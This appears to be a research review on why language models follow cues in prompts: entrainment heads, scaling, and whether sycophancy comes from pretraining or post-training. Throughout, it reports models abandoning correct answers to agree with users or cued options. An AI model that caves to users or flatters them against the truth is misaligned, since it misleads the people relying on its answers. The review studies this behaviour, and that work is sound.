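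### Where meaning changes the effect

If models only copied words, true and false sentences would have the same effect. Niu and colleagues tested this with counterfactual contexts, which state something false about another subject, such as "Japan is in Africa" before the question about Greece. "Africa" gained more from that sentence than "Asia" did from "Japan is in Asia". They conclude that entrainment occurs whatever the context means, but its size depends on the meaning.

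The effect on the correct answer also depends on the context. For questions about national currencies, related sentences raised the correct answer's probability from 19 to 51 per cent, while irrelevant sentences and random tokens made almost no difference. For questions about national languages, like the earlier one about Argentina, related sentences raised it from 23 to 56 per cent, but irrelevant sentences did the same. Random tokens lowered it to 18 per cent. Perhaps any plain factual sentence is enough to show that a question about language should be answered literally.

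*Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) describes a two-step way that irrelevant text can mislead a model. The model selects an abstract class of answer, and features of the context then influence which member of the class it picks. Copying alone can't explain such errors, because it doesn't involve selecting a class.

### Finding the entrainment heads

Attention heads are a natural place to look for a copying mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, far too many to test every combination, and testing them one at a time would miss heads that work together. Niu and colleagues therefore used differentiable masking, which uses training to search for the combination.

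They gave each head a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0, and each switch a trainable number that makes "off" more or less likely. Gradient-based training can't directly adjust a switch that jumps between two values. The program therefore adds random noise to the number, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and rounds it to set the switch, but it calculates the next adjustment as if it had not rounded. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The training minimises

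ℓ(distracting) − ℓ(correct) + λ × (expected share of heads switched off),

so it favours switching off a head only if the correct answer's lead grows by enough to outweigh the penalty. The researchers trained the switches on 80 per cent of the prompts, chose the best version on another 10 per cent and tested it on the rest.

The search switched off 36 heads for countries and their capitals, and between 30 and 110 for each of the 15 relations, or roughly 3 to 11 per cent of all heads. With the 36 heads on, the context raised the distracting capital's logit by 4.2 and its average rank among all tokens from about 1,757th to 38th. With them off, the logit rose by only 0.1 and the average rank was about 1,290th. The intervention removed a clear case of entrainment, but it corrected no wrong answers because the correct capital ranked first throughout, even with the context present and every head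 on.

The change seems to have harmed other abilities only slightly on average. On ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, accuracy fell from 56.3 to 55.5 per cent, although virology lost 5 points. Spelling correction and translation from examples lost at most about 3 points. The effect on factual recall is less certain. The share of landmark questions for which the right country was the top answer fell from 72 to 54.5 per cent, while the same score for national languages rose from 37 to 60. Niu and colleagues consider top-answer scores unstable and rely on whether the right answer is in the top three or top ten. But the altered model's top-three and top-ten scores are identical in all 15 relations, which suggests an error in the table.

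Five repeat searches for countries and capitals each switched off between 60 and 96 heads. For any two searches, 32 to 55 per cent of the heads found by either were found by both, compared with 3 to 5 per cent expected by chance. The selection is evidently not random, but the list of heads is not unique, and other heads may take over when some are switched off.

Because the lists differed, Niu and colleagues also concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, instead searched for 80 heads that reduce entrainment across 19 relations together. Of these, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation search. Switching off the common set worked slightly better on average than switching off a relation's own set, and did less damage to ordinary recall. Sets from a single relation still worked best on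 that relation and worst on unrelated ones, so the heads are partly shared and partly specific. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, also found shared heads in three model families, and Gupta and colleagues found heads shared by several kinds of answer cue.

### The difference from induction heads

Induction heads, a copying mechanism researchers already knew of, depend on a repeated pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. After A B … A, an induction head attends to the B that followed the first A and raises the probability that B comes next. Entrainment doesn't need a second A, and the token "Promotion" gains probability even at the start of a prompt, where no token comes before it to form a pattern.

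Random tokens give the clearest evidence for entrainment, because in other prompts it is harder to separate from induction. "On the inside, bananas are white" contains "are white", and the question about mangoes ends in "They are", so an induction head could also promote "white". Liu and Chu's measurements have the same problem. Liu and Chu calculate the probability of a whole sentence from the context, token by token, and after the first few tokens the sentence itself supplies the repeated pattern.

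Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, separated copying that depends on a repeated token from copying that doesn't. They changed A B … A into C B … A, which removes the repeat of A but leaves B in place. The heads they had selected for copying kept 7 to 26 per cent of their direct contribution to B, while induction heads kept at most 4 per cent. A single head can therefore do both kinds of copying, but in the selected heads copying is much weaker without a repeat.

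There is good evidence that induction develops in pretraining. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that the ability to repeat sequences appears early in training, even in small models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) relates the formation of induction heads to how often and how reliably word pairs recur in the training text. The evidence is less direct for entrainment, but four of the five models that Niu and colleagues tested are base models, so post-training can't be its only source.

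### Larger models

Niu and colleagues saw no difference in their findings between smaller and larger models. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, looked more closely at seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the boost to the distracting token with

E(N) = aN<sup>b</sup>,

where *N* is the number of parameters. A negative *b* means that the boost shrinks as models grow. In the table, the lead is the correct answer's logit minus the distracting token's when the context is present.

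| Context | Boost, 111M | Boost, 13B | b | Lead, 111M | Lead, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.7 | 2.3 | −0.33 | −5.5 | 1.0 |
| Related | 7.1 | 3.9 | −0.14 | −4.1 | 4.4 |
| Irrelevant | 3.0 | 4.6 | +0.09 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Random | 0.8 | 2.0 | +0.22 | 5.5 | 8.2 |

The boost changed in the same directions in Pythia, another family of open models. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at filtering out claims that conflict with their knowledge, but also copy arbitrary words more strongly. In the random condition, the boost did grow with model size, but the correct answer's lead without a context grew by more, from 6.3 to 10.4. On average, a random token was therefore further from overtaking the correct answer in the largest model than in the smallest.

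The counterfactual result also needs careful interpretation because its contexts make a false claim about the subject of the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital, whereas the contexts Niu and colleagues used concern another subject. In addition, about a third of the fall in the boost occurs because the largest model already gave the false answer a higher logit without the context.

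Newer models only partly repeat the pattern. Liu and Chu measured the average increase in log-probability per token for whole sentences. For statements of opinion, the increase shrank from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest they tested. True factual statements followed the same trend, but the increase for counterfactual statements grew slightly with model size, the reverse of the Cerebras-GPT result. Since whole sentences also allow induction, the two studies may be measuring different mixtures of copying.

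### Does copying cause the wrong answers?

If copying were the main reason that added text leads to wrong answers, switching off the entrainment heads should restore the right answers. Liu and Chu tested this in six models, three base and three instruction-tuned. Adding a true statement about another subject lowered average accuracy from 77.5 to 60.7 per cent.

| Heads switched off | Rise in log-probability per token | Accuracy with the context | Accuracy without it |
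|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 60.7% | 77.5% |
| Shared by at least half of the relations | 1.11 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Found for the relation in question | 0.05 | 62.1% | 70.7% |

Removing almost all of the entrainment recovered less than a tenth of the lost accuracy. The heads for each relation also support ordinary recall, as the last column shows, so damage to recall may have hidden part of the benefit. Some of the original loss may also be a scoring artefact, because Liu and Chu marked the answers by string matching. When they gave the tuned Gemma-2-9B its own earlier answer as context, its accuracy fell from 81 to 53 per cent. Seeing that answer should hardly have stopped the model from repeating it, so the form of its replies may have changed.

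*The Intrusion Pathway* offers a reason why copying and errors don't always occur together. In one of its examples, putting "Computers are useful" before a question about Germany's capital lowers the logit of "Berlin". Raising the logit of "Computers" would reduce Berlin's probability but leave its logit unchanged. Kukreja and colleagues therefore looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text while contributing less to the correct answer, and split each head's output into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from the rest of the prompt, including the question. The part from the irrelevant text promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer. The correct answer lost support mainly because the part from the rest of the prompt had shrunk.

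Attention weights add up to one, so attention to the added sentence leaves less for the question. Irrelevant sentences reduced support for the correct answer much less relative to neutral filler text than relative to no added text, which suggests that filler does much of the same harm. An irrelevant cue can therefore weaken support for the correct answer even if none of the cue's words is a possible answer.

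Interventions support this account. Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten of these heads, 1 per cent of the total, from attending to the context. On average, this recovered 57 per cent of the lost accuracy across four tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and medical questions. But stopping the copying heads from attending to irrelevant text changed the correct answer's logit by about 0.1 or less. None of the 20 heads most strongly linked to the loss of support is among the 36 that Niu and colleagues found for countries and capitals. This is weaker evidence, because two random sets of those sizes would have no heads in common about half the time.

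## Whether cue-following comes from post-training or is already in the base model

A base model might follow a remark such as "I think the answer is B" simply by copying the letter B from the prompt. But many researchers attribute the behaviour mainly to post-training. They call it sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when the users are wrong, and they suspect that models learn it through feedback from people who prefer agreement. If they are right, base models should hardly react to such cues, and differences between assistants should come from how developers post-trained them.

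### How a preference for agreement can enter training

Preference training often begins with a reward model, a network that scores responses. Developers fit its scores *r* to people's choices between two responses, y and z, so that

P(people prefer y to z) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(z) − r(y)]).

If people tend to choose responses that agree with them, agreement earns a higher score. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that people do this. Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written response that agreed with the user over a correct one.

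Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. They consider an idealised form of training that maximises the score while keeping the model close to its starting point. The exact solution reweights the base model's own responses:

P<sub>trained</sub>(y) ∝ P<sub>base</sub>(y) × exp(β r(y)),

where a larger β means that training pursues the score harder. Suppose a user has said something false. Let *m*<sub>agree</sub> be the average of exp(β r) over the base model's responses that agree, and *m*<sub>other</sub> the average over the rest. It follows that

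odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (m<sub>agree</sub> / m<sub>other</sub>).

If the ratio is 2, a model that agreed in 20 per cent of its responses will agree in 33 per cent after training. Training increases agreement if and only if the ratio is above 1. Shapira and colleagues often found reward models that scored agreement higher, and this changed the language models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

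Under this formula, training multiplies the base model's odds of agreeing, so at the same ratio a base model that agreed 1 per cent of the time would agree only 2 per cent of the time after training. A high rate of agreement after training therefore requires either a very strong preference for agreement or a base model that already agrees fairly often.

### Base models that hardly react

The strongest evidence that base models ignore cues comes from *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026). The study tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using seven kinds of cue, such as a user's suggestion or a fake earlier answer. The base and post-trained versions of each model received identical prompts. In the table, "switched" counts right answers that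 changed to the cued option, and "kept" counts those that stayed right.

| Model | Base, switched | Base, kept | Post-trained, switched | Post-trained, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 3,162 | 5,953 | 6,733 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 3,925 | 5,222 | 11,236 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 1,342 | 5,626 | 5,664 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 3,427 | 7,146 | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 4,668 | 3,677 | 11,906 |

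Four of the five base models switched less than 5 per cent as often as their post-trained versions, and Llama's base model switched only 0.2 per cent as often. Having few right answers to switch from can keep these raw counts low, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's base model kept 3,162 right answers.

A base model might encode a cue without acting on it, so Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of the cue in the model's internal vectors. The base models had switched answers too rarely to provide examples, so the researchers grouped prompts by whether the post-trained version had switched or kept its answer. They ran the base model on these prompts and recorded its vectors at the last token. They then subtracted one group's average vector from the other's to get a direction, and tested on a different dataset whether position along this direction distinguished the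 two groups.

The measure of success is the probability that a randomly chosen "switched" prompt lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen "kept" one, so 0.5 is chance. If post-trained models switch mainly on hard questions, a base model might detect the difficulty instead of the cue, so the researchers repeated the test with the cue removed. The table gives averages for the four families other than Qwen.

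| Cue | Post-trained model | Base model | Base model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggested answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The user's suggestion had a clearly detectable effect on the base models, but the other cues had almost none. Gupta and colleagues concluded that post-training largely creates the susceptibility. In OLMo-2, which has public checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), most of the change came with instruction tuning. The share of correct answers that switched rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent at that stage, before any preference training.

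The probe is weaker evidence than the counts. The researchers estimate that the signal is three to five times stronger after post-training, but they subtract the result without the cue only for the base models. For the post-trained models, they subtract the result for a random direction, which does not remove the effect of difficulty. A bigger problem is that the base model's labels are borrowed from its post-trained version, and the two may follow cues on different questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints of 30 open models and found that this is usually the case. After they accounted for answers that change without any pressure, the base model predicted little about which questions its post-trained version would give in on. A probe that relies on the post-trained model's labels could therefore miss the base model's own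 pattern.

Qwen doesn't fit the July conclusion, because its base model switched about one and a half times as often as its post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's developers reported using earlier Qwen assistants to help filter its pretraining data and write some of it. This may have contributed to the exception, but the study could not test this because it compared only released checkpoints.

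### What the chat format hides

Gupta and two colleagues, who had all worked on the July study, reached a different conclusion in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026). A base model has had little or no training on chat markers, so it may not treat the end of a chat prompt as a place to answer the question. That may be why four of the six base models got only 11 to 16 per cent of the questions right in chat format, even without a cue. The researchers therefore also gave both versions of each model the prompts as plain text. The table shows the caving rates on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

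| Model | Chat, base | Chat, post-trained | Questions | Plain text, base | Plain text, post-trained | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 62% | 37 | 70% | 62% | 93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 37% | 51 | 71% | 25% | 207 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 48% | 40 | 75% | 58% | 173 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% | 77% | 31 | 33% | 43% | 142 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 14% | 207 | 51% | 19% | 254 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20% | 15% | 88 | 25% | 8% | 294 |

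In chat format, post-training seems to create caving in both Gemma models, Llama and OLMo-2. In plain text, the base models already cave often, and only OLMo-2 caves more after post-training. Caving fell significantly in four of the other five models, while the fall in Gemma-2-2B was too small to distinguish from chance.

This explains most of the July result but not the 3,162 answers that Llama's base model kept. In the July counts for one small set of questions, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 each had exactly 81 right answers without the cue and kept all 81 with it. Four different models are unlikely to get exactly the same number right if they are responding to the questions. More probably, each gave the same letter every time. That letter would be correct for some questions, and the cue would never change it. If the same happened on the larger sets, many of the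 kept answers show only that the model was not responding to the question.

Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by starting the assistant's turn with "Answer:", so that the next token had to be an answer. With this prefix, switching between chat format and plain text neither created nor removed the effect of a claim in the prompt. The chat markers themselves therefore don't seem to stop base models from following cues, as long as something else shows them where to answer.

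Qwen also looks less exceptional in plain text, where the 7B base model gives in on 51 per cent of questions, in the middle of the range for the six base models. It may instead be unusual in being able to answer questions in chat format. Assistant-written pretraining data could explain that ability, but this would account for familiarity with the format, not unusual susceptibility to cues. Huang and Cai offer some indirect support. They measured how much more often a model gave up an answer after a user stated the opposite opinion than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, as instruction data entered the mixture. Other data entered at the same time, so the instruction data may not be the cause.

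### Eight heads and their weights before post-training

Gupta and colleagues next used activation patching to look for the attention heads that carry a cue's influence. They ran a post-trained model on a prompt with a cue, but replaced one head's output at the last position with its output on the same prompt without the cue. If this restored the right answer, the head had helped carry that influence. They ranked the heads this way, then patched the top eight together.

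In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the eight heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches across four kinds of cue, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8 per cent. When the researchers left out one kind of cue while choosing the heads, the heads they chose still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the switches that cue caused in the two models tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect involved more heads, and the best eight reversed only 44 per cent. In July, the researchers had found that different cues leave different directions in a model's internal vectors. That is consistent with these results, because the same heads can carry different content.

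Patching a finished model shows which heads matter but not which stage of training produced them. Gupta and colleagues therefore replaced the query and output weights of six important heads in each of two post-trained models with the base model's weights. If post-training had taught these heads to follow cues by changing those weights, the models should have followed cues less often after the swap. On questions where cues had already worked, the instruction-tuned Tulu-3 model (built on Llama-3.1-8B) chose the cued answer 81 to 82 per cent of the time with the base weights and 80 per cent with its own. Post-trained Gemma-2-2B chose it 95 to 99 per cent of the time with the base weights and 100 per cent with its own.

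Copying weights can change behaviour in this test. Putting the first 12 layers of the instruction-tuned model into the Llama base model raised the share of cued answers in chat format from 21 to 90 per cent. But a head with base weights still receives its input from layers that post-training has changed, so the experiment on the six heads shows only that the difference in caving does not lie in their query and output weights.

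Evidence from the base models is more limited, because Gupta and colleagues tested whole attention layers there rather than individual heads. They reset one layer at a time to its output without the cue. On average, the most effective layer accounted for 51 per cent of caving in base models and 54 per cent in post-trained ones. This layer was the same in the base and post-trained versions of three of the five models. With so few models, this is only modest support for a shared mechanism.

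### How little tuning it takes

If the heads already exist in the base model, a small amount of training might be enough to make them work in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. They made 50 updates using LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. The tuned model chose the cued answer on 86 to 94 per cent of the questions, compared with 80 per cent for the full instruction-tuned model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Even training on 200 examples of code produced rates of 81 to 91 per cent.

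Those rates are high partly because the researchers used questions on which another post-trained Llama had already followed the cue. Some of the cued answers may also have been guesses, since the tuned models answered only 48 to 54 per cent of the questions correctly without the cue, compared with 73 per cent for the full model. On 383 questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, susceptibility in chat format was 0.06 for the base model and 0.47 both after tuning on 200 examples and after full instruction tuning. Intervening on the eight heads found in Meta's post-trained Llama also reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the new switches after training on general examples, and 37 to 58 per cent after training on code. The tuning seems to have made the model use much of the same mechanism, although nothing in the examples rewarded agreement.

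Examples in the prompt, without any training, had a weaker effect. Placing eight ordinary user-assistant exchanges before the question raised the base model's susceptibility from 0.06 to 0.14. With the same texts but no user and assistant markers, susceptibility was 0.04. On 41 items that the model answered correctly with both versions, it caved on 46 per cent with the markers and on none without them. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the 41 items came from only 11 different questions, so the exact percentage means little.

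The Llama base model's susceptibility was 0.31 in plain text, which is high but below the instruction-tuned model's 0.47 in chat format. Instruction tuning may therefore have strengthened the effect as well as making it appear in chat format. The two figures come from different formats and from models with different accuracy, so the difference between them isn't a precise measure of any increase.

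### From preference training to reinforcement learning

Two public training recipes, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, end in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards outputs that pass an automatic check. Gupta and colleagues compared each model after this stage with its checkpoint after preference training, in 13 tests across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Susceptibility rose in 12 of the tests, and 11 of these rises were significant after correcting for the number of tests. They ranged from 0.009 to 0.116. Susceptibility stayed the same in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, but reinforcement learning had changed its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion version.

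These rises are hard to attribute to people's preferences, because an automatic check doesn't favour agreement. It's unclear why the stage has this effect. To locate the change in the network, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the attention weights that the other computed in six middle layers. This moved susceptibility to suggested answers 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other checkpoint's level in both Tulu-3 8B and OLMo-2 7B.

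Gupta and colleagues set pass marks in advance for many of their tests, and they list 13 that they missed. One required the six middle layers to transfer more than twice as much of the difference as any control set of layers outside the mechanism. Tulu-3 failed because some random control sets included layer 17, which contains an important head, and transferred 63 to 74 per cent. The researchers then drew 20 new sets without that layer for each model, and all of them transferred less than 30 per cent. This makes their explanation for the failure plausible, but they thought of it only after seeing the result. Another test required the effect of increasing attention to the cue in a base model's middle layers to grow at every step, but in OLMo-2 it fell slightly at the last step. The researchers kept the pass marks in a project log that has no independent record of dates, and most of the 13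 stage tests had no pass mark set in advance.

The mechanism also accounts for less of the cue-following outside multiple choice. When models answered trivia questions without options after a user stated a wrong belief, patching the heads restored 15.6 per cent of the lost answers in Gemma-2-2B, compared with at most 7.1 per cent for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B it restored 4 of 56, only one more than the best random set. The heads mattered more when a user challenged an answer the model had already given. Patching then restored 75 per cent of the abandoned answers in Gemma and 44 per cent in Llama, which was below the 50 per cent pass mark.

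### A claim in the prompt and an objection afterwards

Part of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from arises because the word covers two behaviours. A model may follow a claim that comes with the question, or it may abandon its own answer when the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested both in 13 checkpoints from five training lineages. For claims in the prompt, they separated the strength of the claim's influence from the firmness of the answer:

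lead = log P(own answer) − log P(claimed answer),

push = lead without the claim − lead with it.

The model can switch to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. For example, a push of 3 overcomes a lead of 2 but not a lead of 5. Post-training multiplied the typical lead over the next-best option by about 2 to 20. A post-trained model may therefore switch less often than its base model even if the claim influences both equally.

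The base models already responded to claims, and the order of influence among those claims was nearly the same as in their post-trained versions. Yao and colleagues checked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim had more influence than that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across all lineages and datasets, the direction was the same in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. But a sentence that only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B", had 50–100% as much influence as the professor's claim, which is what contextual entrainment would produce. In base models, a professor's or user's claim added only about one logit to the effect of a mention. After post-training, it added two to four in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly more than before in the models built on Llama.

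Objections, however, affected the post-trained models more than the base models. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, abandoning at most 20 per cent at nearly every level of certainty. The post-trained models abandoned more than half of the answers they were unsure of and 6 to 52 per cent of those they were most certain of. If the user's reply named a wrong option, the post-trained models adopted it on 61 to 100 per cent of questions. The same sentence placed before the question had changed only 12 to 52 per cent of their answers. Base models also sometimes adopted the named option, and Llama's did so about half the time. This may be partly because they copied the letter from the reply.

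*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. When users argued against correct answers, the base models abandoned 59 to 78 per cent of them, more than any of their post-trained versions did. But these users gave reasons and even citations, and the score counts every change from right to wrong, including those that a neutral follow-up might cause. Such changes can be common in models without post-training. Huang and Cai found that OLMo-3 7B, at the end of the main stage of pretraining, changed 46 per cent of planted answers after the user said only that they had been looking at the question again.

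In other tests by Yang and colleagues, a user stated an opinion and asked the model to choose between two positions. The base models took the user's side 71 to 72 per cent of the time, the instruction-tuned versions 80 to 92 per cent, and the final versions 92 to 94 per cent. If a model that ignored the user would score about 50 per cent, roughly half of the final tendency was already in the base model. Across three benchmarks and three models, preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. This suggests that preference training isn't the main source of agreement in these three recipes. It doesn't refute Shapira and colleagues, whose formula allows agreement to fall if the reward model favours corrections.

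### Exchanging the instruction data

Comparing a base model with its finished version shows when a behaviour appears, but not whether the finished model would behave differently if it had started from another base. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a design they call cross-tuning. They trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets: Tulu-2, originally used for OLMo, and Flan, originally used for T5. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the new weights can affect the result.

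They scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, systematic departures from rational judgement known from research on people. A score compares the model's average answers to two versions of a question, one neutral and one designed to trigger the bias. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no consistent effect. Bias scores varied somewhat more between seeds than knowledge-test results did. The averages over three seeds correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own instruction-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

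Each model then had a list of scores, which the researchers treated as a point in space. If pretraining determines the biases, models with the same base should lie close together, whereas if the instruction data does, models with the same dataset should. One measure of this is the silhouette score. For a model whose average distance to its own group is *a* and to the other group *b*, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

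and the researchers averaged it over all the models.

| Grouping | One score per bias | Separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. A clustering program given no information about the training divided the models by base, with two exceptions. The same pattern appeared in Llama-2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned on two datasets.

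However, the separation is small, with a best silhouette score of about 0.1 out of a possible 1. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models. The experiment varied only instruction tuning and included no preference training or reinforcement learning. It also used LoRA and a small sample of the Flan data, which may have changed the base models less than full post-training would.

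Whether the result applies to cues depends on the bias. An anchoring test adds a sentence asking whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 per cent to some purpose before asking how much it will allocate. The number gives no evidence about the right amount, so it is a cue in the same sense as an irrelevant fact that contains an answer option. A framing test describes the same treatment by its survival rate or its death rate, which rewords the question without adding anything. Belief bias is even less like a cue, because the model has to judge whether an argument is valid and goes wrong by relying on whether the conclusion is believable. Because Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by their overall profiles across this mixture of 32 biases, their result is indirect evidence that the base model influences which cues work.

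Their base models also showed few of these biases openly. On one test of belief bias, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03 before instruction tuning, and −0.32 and 0.50 after it. When the researchers swapped the instruction data between the two models, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models positive ones. Instruction tuning brought out the bias, but the base model largely determined its direction. Similarly, in the Llama experiment with 200 examples, a small amount of ordinary tuning brought out a tendency it had not taught.

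### Why two recipes on one base can differ

Assistants built from the same base model can still have different weaknesses. Meta's post-trained Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3 8B share a base, but Gupta and colleagues found that susceptibility was 0.15 to 0.16 lower in Meta's model on matched questions. The effect of each post-training stage also varies by recipe. Yao and colleagues found that in OLMo-2, the tendency to abandon an answer after a bare objection grew at every stage. In Tulu-3, it was greatest after instruction tuning, and preference training reduced it.

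Models built on the same base also give in to the user on different questions. Huang and Cai wrote either "wrong" or "acceptable" into the assistant's first answer about a moral story, then had the user state the opposite opinion. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed, the probability that Hermes-3, another model built on Llama-3.1-8B, would change its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94, while for Meta's model it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

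To see where such patterns come from, Huang and Cai tried to predict how strongly pressure would affect a finished model's answer to each question. They first used the answers that an earlier or related model gave without pressure, then added its answers under pressure. For Tulu-3 8B, adding the answers its own preference-training checkpoint gave under pressure removed 85 per cent of the remaining error. Adding those from a model with the same base but different post-training removed 19 per cent. Instruction tuning seems to matter, because five OLMo-3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept much more of the base model's pattern.

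This is compatible with the cross-tuning result that models sharing a base had similar profiles across 32 biases, because two assistants can be similarly prone to anchoring overall and still fail on different questions. Huang and Cai also compared complete recipes, which differ in more than the instruction data.

Pretraining is enough for a cue to change a model's answer. Base models raise the probability of an option that the prompt mentions, give some extra weight to a claim about it, and already seem to contain much of the mechanism by which cues affect answers. Post-training makes the influence appear in chat format, changes how much weight the model gives to a user or an expert, and makes answers firmer. It also adds most of the tendency to change an answer when the user objects without giving a reason. Post-training recipes can differ in how much they change each of these behaviors,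 so a model that resists a suggestion in the question may still change its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?".

Making a model more confident does not reliably reduce caving. Gupta and colleagues artificially raised and lowered confidence in 13 settings, and caving decreased with confidence in seven and increased in six. No one has yet isolated which part of the training recipe makes the difference, because the data, the objective and the length of training all change together from one stage to the next.

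## Experiments that change the training data to see which cues then work

A researcher who controls the training text can change only that text between training runs. If a model follows a cue because of particular wording in its training data, retraining the model with that wording edited should change which cues work.

### Why editing the data is stronger evidence than counting

If a word often comes before worked solutions in the training data, and the trained model also writes worked solutions after that word, the pairing may have caused this behaviour. But the word's meaning may also suit the start of a solution, which would explain both why writers put it there and why the model responds to it. Researchers can't separate these explanations by counting more examples, but they can edit the training data to move the pairing to a word whose meaning doesn't suit it.

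Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a general recipe. Researchers choose test items on which a model shows some behaviour, find the training documents that they think contribute to it, and edit those documents. They then repeat that part of pretraining from a saved checkpoint. If *B* is the measured behaviour,

effect of the edit = B(model trained on edited text) − B(model trained on original text).

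These experiments compare two training runs that should be identical except for the edited feature of the data. If the resulting models' behaviour differs by more than chance variation would produce, the feature is a cause of that behaviour, even if the behaviour has other causes or doesn't disappear after the edit.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tracks how often terms occur during pretraining, but makes no causal claims because pretraining a second model on altered text would be too expensive. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, instead estimated the effect of co-occurrence counts from existing data and concluded that the counts influence factual predictions. Such estimates require assumptions about what else differs between common and rare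 word pairs, whereas editing the training data holds those other things fixed. Editing costs less if only a late stage of training is repeated.

### Two tokens that start a solution

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, took this route. They began with the opening words of a response. For a problem *x*, an opening *c* and the rest of the response *y*,

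P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) × P(y | x, c).

The first factor is how likely the model is to open in a certain way, and the second is what it writes next. Wang and colleagues supplied the opening and let the model continue, so only the second factor mattered.

They chose an opening without using any correct answers. From the 20 openings that the base model Olmo-3-7B was most likely to produce, they picked the one after which its repeated answers to the same problem agreed most. It had two tokens: a full stop with a blank line, which finished the last sentence of the prompt, and "Okay". This opening raised accuracy from 42 to 78 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 45 to 86 per cent on school arithmetic. For Qwen3-14B, the best opening was "Alright" and a comma, which raised its MATH-500 score from 72 to 87 per cent.

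The opening "Okay" gave Olmo hardly any new ability. With 16 attempts at each problem, the model solved 94 per cent of the problems at least once without the cue and 95 per cent with it. But without the cue, it often didn't work through the problem. Many responses began with a single line break, commonly followed by "Answer" or "Problem". Of these, 14 per cent of the "Answer" responses and 1 per cent of the "Problem" responses were right. "Okay" led to a long solution in which the model checked its own steps.

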